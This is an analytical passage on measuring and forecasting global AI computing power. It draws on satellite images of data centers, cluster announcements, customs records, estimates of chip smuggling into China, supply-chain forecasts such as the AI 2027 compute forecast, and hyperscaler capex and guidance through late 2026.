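A still satellite image can show that a fan is turning because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, and moving objects leave colored smears.

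The images can't show what is in the racks, so Epoch AI assumes they hold Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use. That figure covers the whole Horinger New Area, a district with other data centers, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. For Building 6, Epoch AI starts from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips. At 76%, that is 76,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DTs. Each is worth about half an H100, so the total is about 38,000 H100e, close to the 37,000 that the projection adds.

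Epoch AI gives no error range for the site, but a rough one can be estimated from the inputs. The ranges in this table are judgments, except for the 100% limit on how full the racks can be.

| Input | Plausible range | Effect on the August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IT power inferred from cooling | 25% either way | 61,000–101,000 H100e |
| Racks in use | 60–100% | 64,000–107,000 H100e |
| Computing power per megawatt | 15% either way | 69,000–93,000 H100e |
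| All three, if the errors are independent | | 54,000–118,000 H100e |

The top of the combined range is a little over twice the bottom, about the same ratio as in many of Epoch AI's chip sales estimates.

Not knowing the chip type would make the range much wider. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt. Colossus, the Memphis data center of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had about 670 in early 2025, when it ran 200,000 H100s and H200s on roughly 300 MW. Estimating memory also requires knowing the exact model within a chip generation, which satellite images can't show. A building with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs holds 19 million GB if they are B200s and 29 million GB if they are B300s.

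### Clusters that companies announce

Before satellite surveys covered many sites, the main public evidence was what owners said about their own systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each was on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it opened. Most of the data came from company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and a database of notable AI models.

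For the growth rates, they used the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

| Quantity | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5 (90% interval 2.4–2.7) |
| Number of chips | 1.6 (1.5–1.8) |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 (1.5–1.7) |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 |
| Power | 2.0 |

Performance doubled every nine months, while cost and power doubled about once a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so they contributed equally to the total performance growth of about 2.5 times a year. Power grew more slowly than performance because performance per watt improved by 34% a year.

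The narrow interval for performance does not include the uncertainty from the choice of starting year. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 GPUs. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast in March 2025, which is a growth factor of only about 1.9 a year. Summit was well above the trend line, as were several other large scientific machines from 2017 and 2018. Pilz and colleagues left the years before 2019 out of the regression because they had too little data, and they acknowledge that including those years would probably lower the estimated growth in chip numbers.

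The sample covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, with far better coverage of the largest systems. It includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, but only about 15% of the chips that the largest companies owned. Owners have more reason to announce a record-breaking system than the tenth similar building or one that only serves users. Google's TPUs are especially scarce in the data because Google uses them itself and says little about where they are.

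This bias probably distorts the trend for leading systems only slightly, as long as companies were about equally eager to publicize them throughout. It matters more for shares of the total. Companies' share of performance in the sample rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and some of that rise could come from companies announcing more of what they built. In the sample, 75% of performance is in the US and 15% is in China. If the US share of the missing systems were 65%, and the sample covered 15% of capacity, the true US share would be about 66.5%.

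Announcements of future clusters are even weaker evidence. For its cluster database, Epoch AI often has to guess the number of chips from the announced megawatts. The French company Sesterce, for example, announced 500,000 GPUs and 600 MW for two sites by 2028. Epoch AI judged the two figures inconsistent, relied on the power figure, and entered 300,000 GPUs.

### The largest site

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026.

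The seven-month doubling time is based on the record-holder over less than two years, in 8-bit operations, while the nine-month one is based on the top ten over six years, in 16-bit operations. They measure different things, so extending both trends to a later date is a better test than comparing their rates. In early November 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Horinger's capacity at 7% of it. Horinger had 81,000 H100e, so Colossus 2 had about 1.16 million, or 1.1 to 1.25 million allowing for rounding in the 7%. The seven-month trend gives 1.33 million for that date, and the nine-month trend, starting from Colossus's 200,000 in March 2025, gives about 0.9 million. The actual figure was between the two, slightly closer to the faster trend.

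The June data also included dated predictions for named sites, and the older cluster database has earlier plans for some of the same ones.

| Site | Earlier plan for 2026 | Latest observation in June 2026 | Prediction in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.4 million H100e | 560,000 | 1.1 million by July 1, 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 680,000 | 370,000 | 740,000 by June 14, 2026 |
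| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 1.8 million | 450,000 | 890,000 by February 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 760,000 | 510,000 | 1.0 million by November 1, 2026 |

The June prediction for Colossus 2 was right about the site's size, but its accuracy on the date is less clear because the site could have reached 1.1 million at any time before November. Epoch AI also expected Prometheus to reach 1.0 million by October 1. Prometheus and Abilene both remained smaller than Colossus 2, which fits the predictions but would also fit long delays, so only the size prediction for Colossus 2 has been confirmed.

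The earlier plans were less accurate. Elon Musk said Colossus 2 would have its 550,000 Blackwell GPUs by about the middle of 2026, and in April it had less than half of the planned computing power. The Wisconsin plan included four large buildings in 2026, but the June data put half that capacity in 2027. Atlanta and Abilene, however, were on course to match or beat their plans. A prediction made a few months ahead from a nearly finished building is more reliable than one made from an announcement.

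After 2026, the construction that Epoch AI knew about in June falls behind the trend. The next predicted record after Colossus 2 is 2.0 million H100e at a Google site in October 2027, when the seven-month trend would reach 3.9 million. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028, compared with 5.2 million on the trend. Sites take up to two years to build, so any site that will set a record before late 2027 is probably already under construction. However, Epoch AI may have missed some of these sites, and owners can raise a site's capacity by installing Rubin chips where the plans assumed Blackwells.

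The power record has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is a factor of 2.3 a year, compared with 3.3 for computing power. This implies that the largest sites get about 43% more computing power from each megawatt every year, so a forecaster who converts a 2028 power permit at today's ratio would greatly underestimate the site's computing power.

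The June table also has a row, labeled as a test of cooling quantities, that repeats the figures for Google's Omaha site, so adding up every row would count the site twice.

### Following chips through customs

Customs records show chips in transit, including those headed for buildings that no analyst has found, whereas satellite images show evidence of chips after they arrive. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an explorer that uses these records to estimate where chips end up. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何, 2026) reports that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

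The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Taiwan's exports cover most of the world's supply. Domestic production figures account for chips that never cross a border, such as most of Huawei's.

AI chips are hard to find in customs records because customs offices sort goods by numerical codes, and no code covers AI chips alone. Nvidia uses 8471.50 for servers and 8473.30 for accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, but those codes also cover other computers and parts. The US has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but Federal Reserve staff (2026) found that imports under it are far too small to match what TSMC makes for Nvidia, probably because GPUs usually arrive inside cards or servers.

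Countries also classify the same goods differently. Federal Reserve staff therefore compared US and Taiwanese records for three codes combined (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30), which covered roughly $13 billion of trade in July 2025. Combining codes reduces classification errors but includes more goods unrelated to AI. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to pick out every ten-digit code for products used to build or run AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. The category is useful for measuring spending but far too broad for counting chips.

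Customs records give values, so analysts divide by a price, as they do with company revenue:

H100e = value of AI hardware imported ÷ price per H100e

The price per H100e varies enormously between chips. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allow a comparison:

| Goods | Value | Computing power | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s that Nvidia sold legally to China | almost $18 billion | 220,000 H100e | $82,000 |
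| H100s in one alleged diversion case | $250 million | 10,000 H100e | $25,000 |
| Servers in the Supermicro case, about half with B200s | $2.5 billion | 141,000 H100e | $18,000 |

Converting the value of China's H20 imports into computing power at the Supermicro price would overestimate their computing power more than fourfold. The H20's low arithmetic speed also explains much of why China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power. But the H20 has 96 GB of HBM, more than an H100. The $18 billion bought about 1.5 million H20s with roughly 140 million GB of memory in total, as much as 1.8 million H100s, so China's share of the world's AI memory is probably well above 10%.

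Re-exports are the third problem. Suppose Taiwan ships $100 million of GPU boards to Mexico, where a factory builds them into $140 million of servers for the US. Adding up every country's imports gives $240 million and counts the chips twice. Subtracting exports from imports gives the US the right $140 million but leaves Mexico with minus $40 million, because the servers are worth more than the boards. An analyst has to follow the chips through such hubs and remove the value that assembly adds. Mexico is a large hub, and Waugh found it important for both US imports and US exports of AI-related products.

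Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal a hidden route. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 130,000 to 180,000 H100e. Smuggling is a good explanation, since a smuggler has to deceive the exporting country but breaks no Chinese law by selling the chips in China. But servers made in Malaysia and shipped through a third country would produce the same gap, because importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries usually record where they are going.

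The customs estimate of the US share is 72%, close to the 75% that Pilz and colleagues found in their clusters. The two methods have almost no data in common, so their agreement is good evidence that about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the US. They agree less well on China, where the customs estimate is 10% and the cluster estimate is 15%.

### China, the hardest case

China's stock of AI chips comes from legal imports, Huawei and other Chinese designers, and smuggling. Only the legal imports show up properly in company accounts.

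Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, the top of the range of earlier estimates, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It based the 2026 figure on the memory available for each chip. Epoch AI provides the chip counts and the total computing power. The split in the last column comes from counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Computing power |
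|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory with lower bandwidth than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in late 2024 or smuggled later | 430,000 | 340,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 H100e |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 H100e |

The total is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units.

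Other estimates of Chinese production look much lower. The Institute for Progress calculated that one million chips, mostly H200s, would be about four times what China could make in 2026. That implies roughly 250,000 H100e, less than a third of the 880,000 Epoch AI estimates for Huawei alone. Much of the gap may come from what counts as domestic. Only 120,000 of Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e are from chips with Chinese HBM, or 500,000 if the 950PR is included. The rest depends on foreign memory that Huawei can't count on getting again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, since Huawei's running total would pass three million early in 2028 if its output kept doubling from 880,000.

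Domestic HBM matters more for the years after 2026. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM carry 96 GB each, or 23 million GB in total. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would carry about 1.7 billion GB if they had 288 GB each. Epoch AI expects this 73-fold gap in usable HBM to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC expand. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power would therefore stay near 1% of Nvidia's. An error in the CXMT forecast would affect the estimate of China's memory supply much more than the estimated balance of computing power.

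The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but half the bandwidth, at 1.6 TB/s. Huawei designed it for processing a user's prompt, which takes more arithmetic per byte than generating the answer. It is therefore poorly suited to generating text, and it makes up half of Huawei's 2026 chips.

#### How much has been smuggled

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100e, then corrects for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each handles.

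The first method's result depends mostly on the detection rate. Before the other corrections, the 282,000 H100e in known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators found 80% of diverted chips, or 2.8 million if they found 10%. Epoch AI treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible and bases its central value of 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, not chip diversion.

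Two of the known cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged computing power. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 GPUs the company reportedly imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Some of the 50,000 unaccounted for may be in a warehouse.

| Estimate | Smuggled through 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
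| Epoch AI, from diversions | 530,000 H100e | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | 700,000 H100e | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of its parts because averaging independent estimates cancels some of their errors. These two estimates share several cases, so they aren't fully independent and the interval should be wider. ChinaTalk's estimate adds little support because it started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, and Epoch AI's numbers for sellers and volumes come largely from the same source.

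Units can cause confusion too. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. This could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips, but it is also close to ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), which measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

C4ADS (2026), a US research group, studied trade documents covering only six months and counted only chips that the records named explicitly. It concluded that its total was almost certainly too low. Such documents can prove that a route exists, but they can't determine the detection rate.

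Estimates of China's stock differ most on smuggling, because nobody observes it directly. Legal imports and domestic production came to about 1.2 million H100e through 2025. Adding the low, middle and high smuggling estimates gives totals of 1.5, 1.9 and 2.8 million, or between 7% and 14% of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world. The explorer's 10% falls within that range, and the 15% from the cluster data is just above it.

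Even chips that nobody is hiding can be hard to assign to a country. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. They have almost as much computing power as the central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025, and they hold about 85 million GB of memory. Any estimate for 2026 would change noticeably depending on whether they are counted as Chinese. A chip's location also doesn't always show who uses it, because Chinese companies can legally rent many chips in other countries.

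The comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 is fairly robust to these uncertainties. Horinger's range of 54,000 to 118,000 H100e is 5% to 10% of Colossus 2's capacity, so no plausible error in reading the images would make the two sites comparable. The gap in memory is smaller. If all its chips were 910Cs, Horinger would have about 100,000 of them, with 13 million GB of memory. That is 12% of the roughly 107 million GB that Colossus 2 would have if SpaceXAI installed B200s and B300s in the planned proportions. But one site is weak evidence of China's total capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported only three Chinese sites among the top 60, and staff at the Federal Reserve treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because so much of China's capacity is out of public view.

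### How much the physical evidence adds

Satellite surveys still miss more than half of the world's AI computing power. Liang estimated that the sites in Epoch AI's data held about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the total. By September, Epoch AI's coverage had risen to 44%, and its site count had grown from just over 60 to 86. Most of the increase in coverage must have come from adding sites to the database, because construction could not have raised it that much in two months. A growth rate fitted to the database's total would therefore be meaningless, but the record for the largest site is much less sensitive to new entries.

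The evidence is independent of Nvidia's accounts, so it can be used to check them. It is less independent of other estimates. Epoch AI uses its data center analysis to help estimate who owns the world's chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Agreement between that analysis and the ownership estimates therefore proves little. Epoch AI also relied partly on satellite images for an early estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which was too high.

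Physical evidence is much better for estimating dates than quantities. The images of Horinger place the start of Building 4 between March 5 and May 12, 2026. World chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, so an error of 68 days in the date is equivalent to an error of about 19% in quantity. An estimate of the number of chips inside the same building could be wrong by a factor of two. Images are therefore most useful for checking whether and when the chips that companies report selling have a powered building to go into.

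## Forecasts built from the supply chain, and how they have fared

A trend line extends past growth as a single number. A structural forecast splits growth into parts, estimates each part from its own evidence, and multiplies them:

computing power made in a year = chip area made × performance per unit of area

The forecaster then compares the chip area with what packaging lines, memory makers and wafer factories can supply, and lowers the estimate if it exceeds that limit. Errors in the parts multiply too, so the total isn't necessarily more accurate than a trend line. The advantage is that the forecaster can use later data to find which part was wrong.

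### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The best-known example is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean estimated that the world had 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 and projected that this stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million by the end of 2027.

The annual growth rate is 1.35 for better chips multiplied by 1.65 for more chips. The 1.35 comes from an Epoch AI trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin to do six times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 on about 2.4 times the silicon area. That would be a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area in three years, or 1.35-fold a year.

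The 1.65 figure comes from packaging and HBM. Dean expected capacity for both to double every year, but he divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

The table gives chip area in H100-sized chips. The last two columns use later figures from Epoch AI, in which the stock tripled during 2025 to 20 million H100e and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The 2026 figures in those columns assume that sales grow by another factor of 2.5.

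| Year | Dean: chip area | Dean: performance per area (H100 = 1) | Dean: H100e made | Dean: stock at year-end | Later estimate: H100e sold | Later estimate: stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 0.66 | 2 million | 4 million | 1.4 million | 1.7 million |
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million | 4.9 million | 6.7 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million | 13.3 million | 20 million |
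| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million | 33 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million | | |

Dean's estimate of the stock at the end of 2024 was about 27% too high, and his growth forecast for 2025 was too low, at 2.1-fold instead of threefold. These errors nearly canceled by the end of 2025, when his forecast was only 10% below the later count, so that figure alone makes the model look more accurate than it was. Because his forecast growth remains too low, his figure for the end of 2026 is probably about 25% too low. Epoch AI expects 23 million H100e from Nvidia alone in 2026, almost as much as Dean expected worldwide.

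The high starting level came from old chips. Dean's figures imply that the world already had 2 million H100e before 2023, or more than 6 million A100s. That seems too many, since Nvidia later sold only about 4 million of the much more popular Hoppers outside China. But Epoch AI's count starts in 2022 and leaves out several companies before 2024, so it is somewhat too low for those years.

The low growth rate came from the production estimate. TSMC's average packaging capacity roughly doubled in 2025, from 26,000 to 54,000 wafers a month, while Dean's estimate of chip area grew only 1.64-fold. If chip area grew in line with packaging capacity, the 2.7-fold growth in sales implies that performance per area grew about 1.3-fold, close to Dean's 1.35. He probably allowed too much for harder manufacturing, since TSMC kept packaging yields high while it expanded.

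Dean also thought wafers were very unlikely to limit production within three years, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023. That was right for 2025 but wrong for 2026, when AI chips used nearly 60% of 3 nm output. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis projection that this share will reach 86% in 2027. Dean missed the rapid shift to 3 nm because he combined the output of the two processes.

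His estimate for Rubin was too high for 16-bit arithmetic, where the gain over the H100 was only fourfold, but too low for the 8-bit arithmetic that H100e measures.

The structural forecast predicted the total no better than a trend line would have. Epoch AI's older estimate for Nvidia's installed chips, 2.3-fold growth a year, would have given almost the same answer from the same starting point. Both were closer than the 64.8 million H100e that three forecasters arrived at on Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025). That figure would require the world to add only about 12 million H100e in 2027, less than it added in 2025. According to EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project is updating Dean's forecast for a new scenario.

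### The same method for memory

Dean treated HBM only as a limit on the number of chips, so his growth rate is weak evidence about total memory. Memory makers' statements support 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold growth in HBM output in 2027, less than his 1.65-fold.

Computing power can still grow much faster, because a Rubin has no more memory than a B300 but about 3.5 times the computing power, measured in H100e. Suppose HBM output grows 1.3-fold and all of it moves from B300s to Rubins. The memory capacity of the chips sold would then grow 1.3-fold, their bandwidth 3.1-fold and their computing power 4.6-fold. Limited supplies of wafers and packaging would probably keep computing power from growing that much, and the switch to Rubins will be gradual. Even so, a forecaster who applies a growth factor of 2.25 or 2.5 to memory capacity in 2027 will almost certainly overestimate it.

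### The ceilings Epoch AI set in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) used the same kind of evidence to estimate how large a single training run could be by 2030. It estimated that chip production would allow one developer to use about 100 million H100e (range 20 million to 400 million) for such a run. It also estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, and a network of data centers across the US 2 to 45 gigawatts.

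The central estimate for chips still looks reasonable, if a little cautious. The world's total stock will probably pass 100 million H100e in 2027, but one company would hold only part of it, so the chip ceiling wasn't necessarily too low. Dean expected the leading AI company to use 15% to 20% of the world's computing power by the end of 2027. At 20%, one company would have 100 million H100e only when the world had 500 million, which would happen in mid-2029 if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year from 53 million at the end of 2026.

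The power ceilings have become outdated faster. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts across its data centers at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 in 2027. In the 2024 study, power also set a lower ceiling than chips, but the worst shortages of 2026 were in memory, wafers and packaging.

### Larger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that AI companies' computing power would soon grow more slowly because each larger step takes longer to build.

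| What the next step requires | Total spending on computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
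| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to a project's lead time. The argument also assumes that investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one, so longer projects mean fewer rounds per decade. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

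The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Companies have dealt with long lead times by committing money years ahead, before they know the returns. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as saying it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations.

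Some lead times were also shorter than in the table. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan that should start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. It had also brought forward its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reported. TSMC can build faster because it can extend existing sites, while memory makers still need more than three years.

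The argument may still prove correct. If investors become less willing to commit money before they see returns, the long lead times will matter much more.

### Running out of other users' chips

AI companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's for as long as they can take over chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The estimate was still below half with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other work.

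In the article's example, the top two companies have 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share rises by a third each year and reaches 80% in just under five years. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry.

The world's stock seems to have grown less than threefold in 2026. If sales grew 2.5-fold, the stock would have grown about 2.65-fold. At that rate, the leaders' share would rise by half each year and reach 80% in a little over three years, around early 2029.

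To keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to increase its spending on chips about 2.7-fold every year (4 ÷ 1.49), assuming performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Spending that started at $1 trillion would exceed $7 trillion two years later. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Spare capacity already appeared scarce in 2026. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% by May. Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, but that only moved chips from one leading AI company to another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, though it cautioned that the two are hard to compare.

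This is the most convincing argument for a slowdown because it doesn't depend on investors' mood. But it applies only to the leading companies' growth. The world could keep adding chips at the same rate even if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

### Spending passes cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. It found that from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capital expenditure grew by 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies as a group would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at that pace.

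The forecast was right about the group. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial site, reported that four large cloud companies spent $25 billion more than their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Their capex had risen by 108% in a year and their operating cash flow by only 10%.

Epoch AI's projection was less accurate for individual companies. Its trend lines showed capex overtaking operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. But Alphabet's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was already negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of TPU inventory and a European fine (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Meta's was also negative that quarter, a year ahead of its trend. Microsoft's operating cash flow still covered its capex, as expected.

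Negative cash flow has not yet limited construction. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the companies now depend more on outside investors, who can change their minds quickly. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares fell 7% after its October results, although the company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities.

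Capex has stayed close to its projected path. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion. The same projection gives $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. A forecast one quarter ahead is an easy test, but third-quarter spending was also strong. Fitzgerald puts it at over $210 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 84% more than a year earlier.

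Analysts expect the growth to stop after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for 2025, $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027, followed by $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Multiplying the growth in spending by the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar gives a second structural forecast:

| Year | Growth in capex | Implied growth in H100e sold |
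|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.87× | 2.8× |
| 2027 | 1.4× | 2.1× |
| 2028–2030 | about 1.0× a year | about 1.5× a year |

If 33 million H100e were sold in 2026 and sales grew 2.1-fold, 2027 would add about 70 million and bring the stock to roughly 120 million, above Dean's 100 million. This assumes that chips' share of capex stays the same and that more expensive memory doesn't slow the improvement in performance per dollar. The HBM price rise that TrendForce forecasts would by itself add almost $5,000 to the cost of the memory in a Rubin.

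Analysts' forecast of flat spending after 2027 deserves little weight, because they have greatly underestimated spending even for the current year. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). They may be forecasting flat spending three years out only because few of them want to predict a boom or a crash.

### How company guidance has changed

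Companies know their own orders and building plans, so their guidance for the next year should be more accurate than outside forecasts. In 2026 they mostly revised that guidance upward.

| Quantity | Early 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue growth in 2026 | about 30% | slightly over 40% | about 44% |
| TSMC's capex | $52–56 billion | $60–64 billion | $60–64 billion |
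| Amazon's capex | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Google's capex | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta's capex | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft's capex | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |

TSMC also made a smaller upward revision in April, forecasting revenue growth of more than 30% and capex near the top of its range, according to Tom's Hardware. Focus Taiwan reported the July increase in capex and, in *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), the October revision.

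The only cut in the table is Microsoft's, of $5 billion. The company attributed it to late deliveries of capacity from other firms, which suggests delays in finishing buildings rather than weaker demand.

From early 2026 to October, the midpoint of TSMC's capex range rose by 15%, and the four cloud companies' combined guidance rose by about 14%. TSMC's packaging plans grew even more. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) relayed a supply-chain report that capacity at the end of 2026 would exceed 130,000 wafers a month, up from an earlier target of 110,000.

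TSMC's longer-term forecasts have risen too. In July it said demand for AI chips would grow faster than its earlier forecast of mid-to-high 50s percent a year, but gave no new number, according to Bits&Chips. Capacity's *TSMC’s $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026) reported that TSMC had, over about two years, raised its forecast for the whole chip market in 2030 from just over $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

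Adding 10% to 15% to early guidance would therefore have improved a forecast for 2026. Making that a rule would be risky because all these revisions come from one boom, when the companies were short of capacity and had good reason to announce only what they were sure they could reach. The industry's mid-2022 forecast of chip sales, by contrast, was far too high.

#### Nvidia's order book

In October 2025, Nvidia expected $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin orders for 2025 and 2026. In March 2026, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, forecast at least $1 trillion through 2027, according to IFP. The second figure covers an extra year, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean Nvidia raised its forecast for 2025 and 2026.

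Later results suggest that the $1 trillion was too low. NVIDIA reported revenue of $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion for the quarters ending in July and October 2026. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter and growth of about 75% in the following fiscal year, which covers most of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Those three quarters total $342 billion. If the quarter before them brought in at least $57 billion, NVIDIA's revenue in the October 2025 quarter, 75% growth would give about $700 billion in fiscal 2028, compared with the roughly $500 billion that the $1 trillion left for 2027.

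These figures are in dollars, and part of the growth will come from higher prices. Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. If prices for the same product rose by 20%, revenue growth of 75% would mean only 46% more hardware. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers, which had reached $540 billion, are better evidence that it expects to build the chips, since it would lose money if demand disappeared.

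### Which limits matter, and when

The table lists the limits in the order they are likely to matter. Their sizes are rough estimates calculated from the figures in this section.

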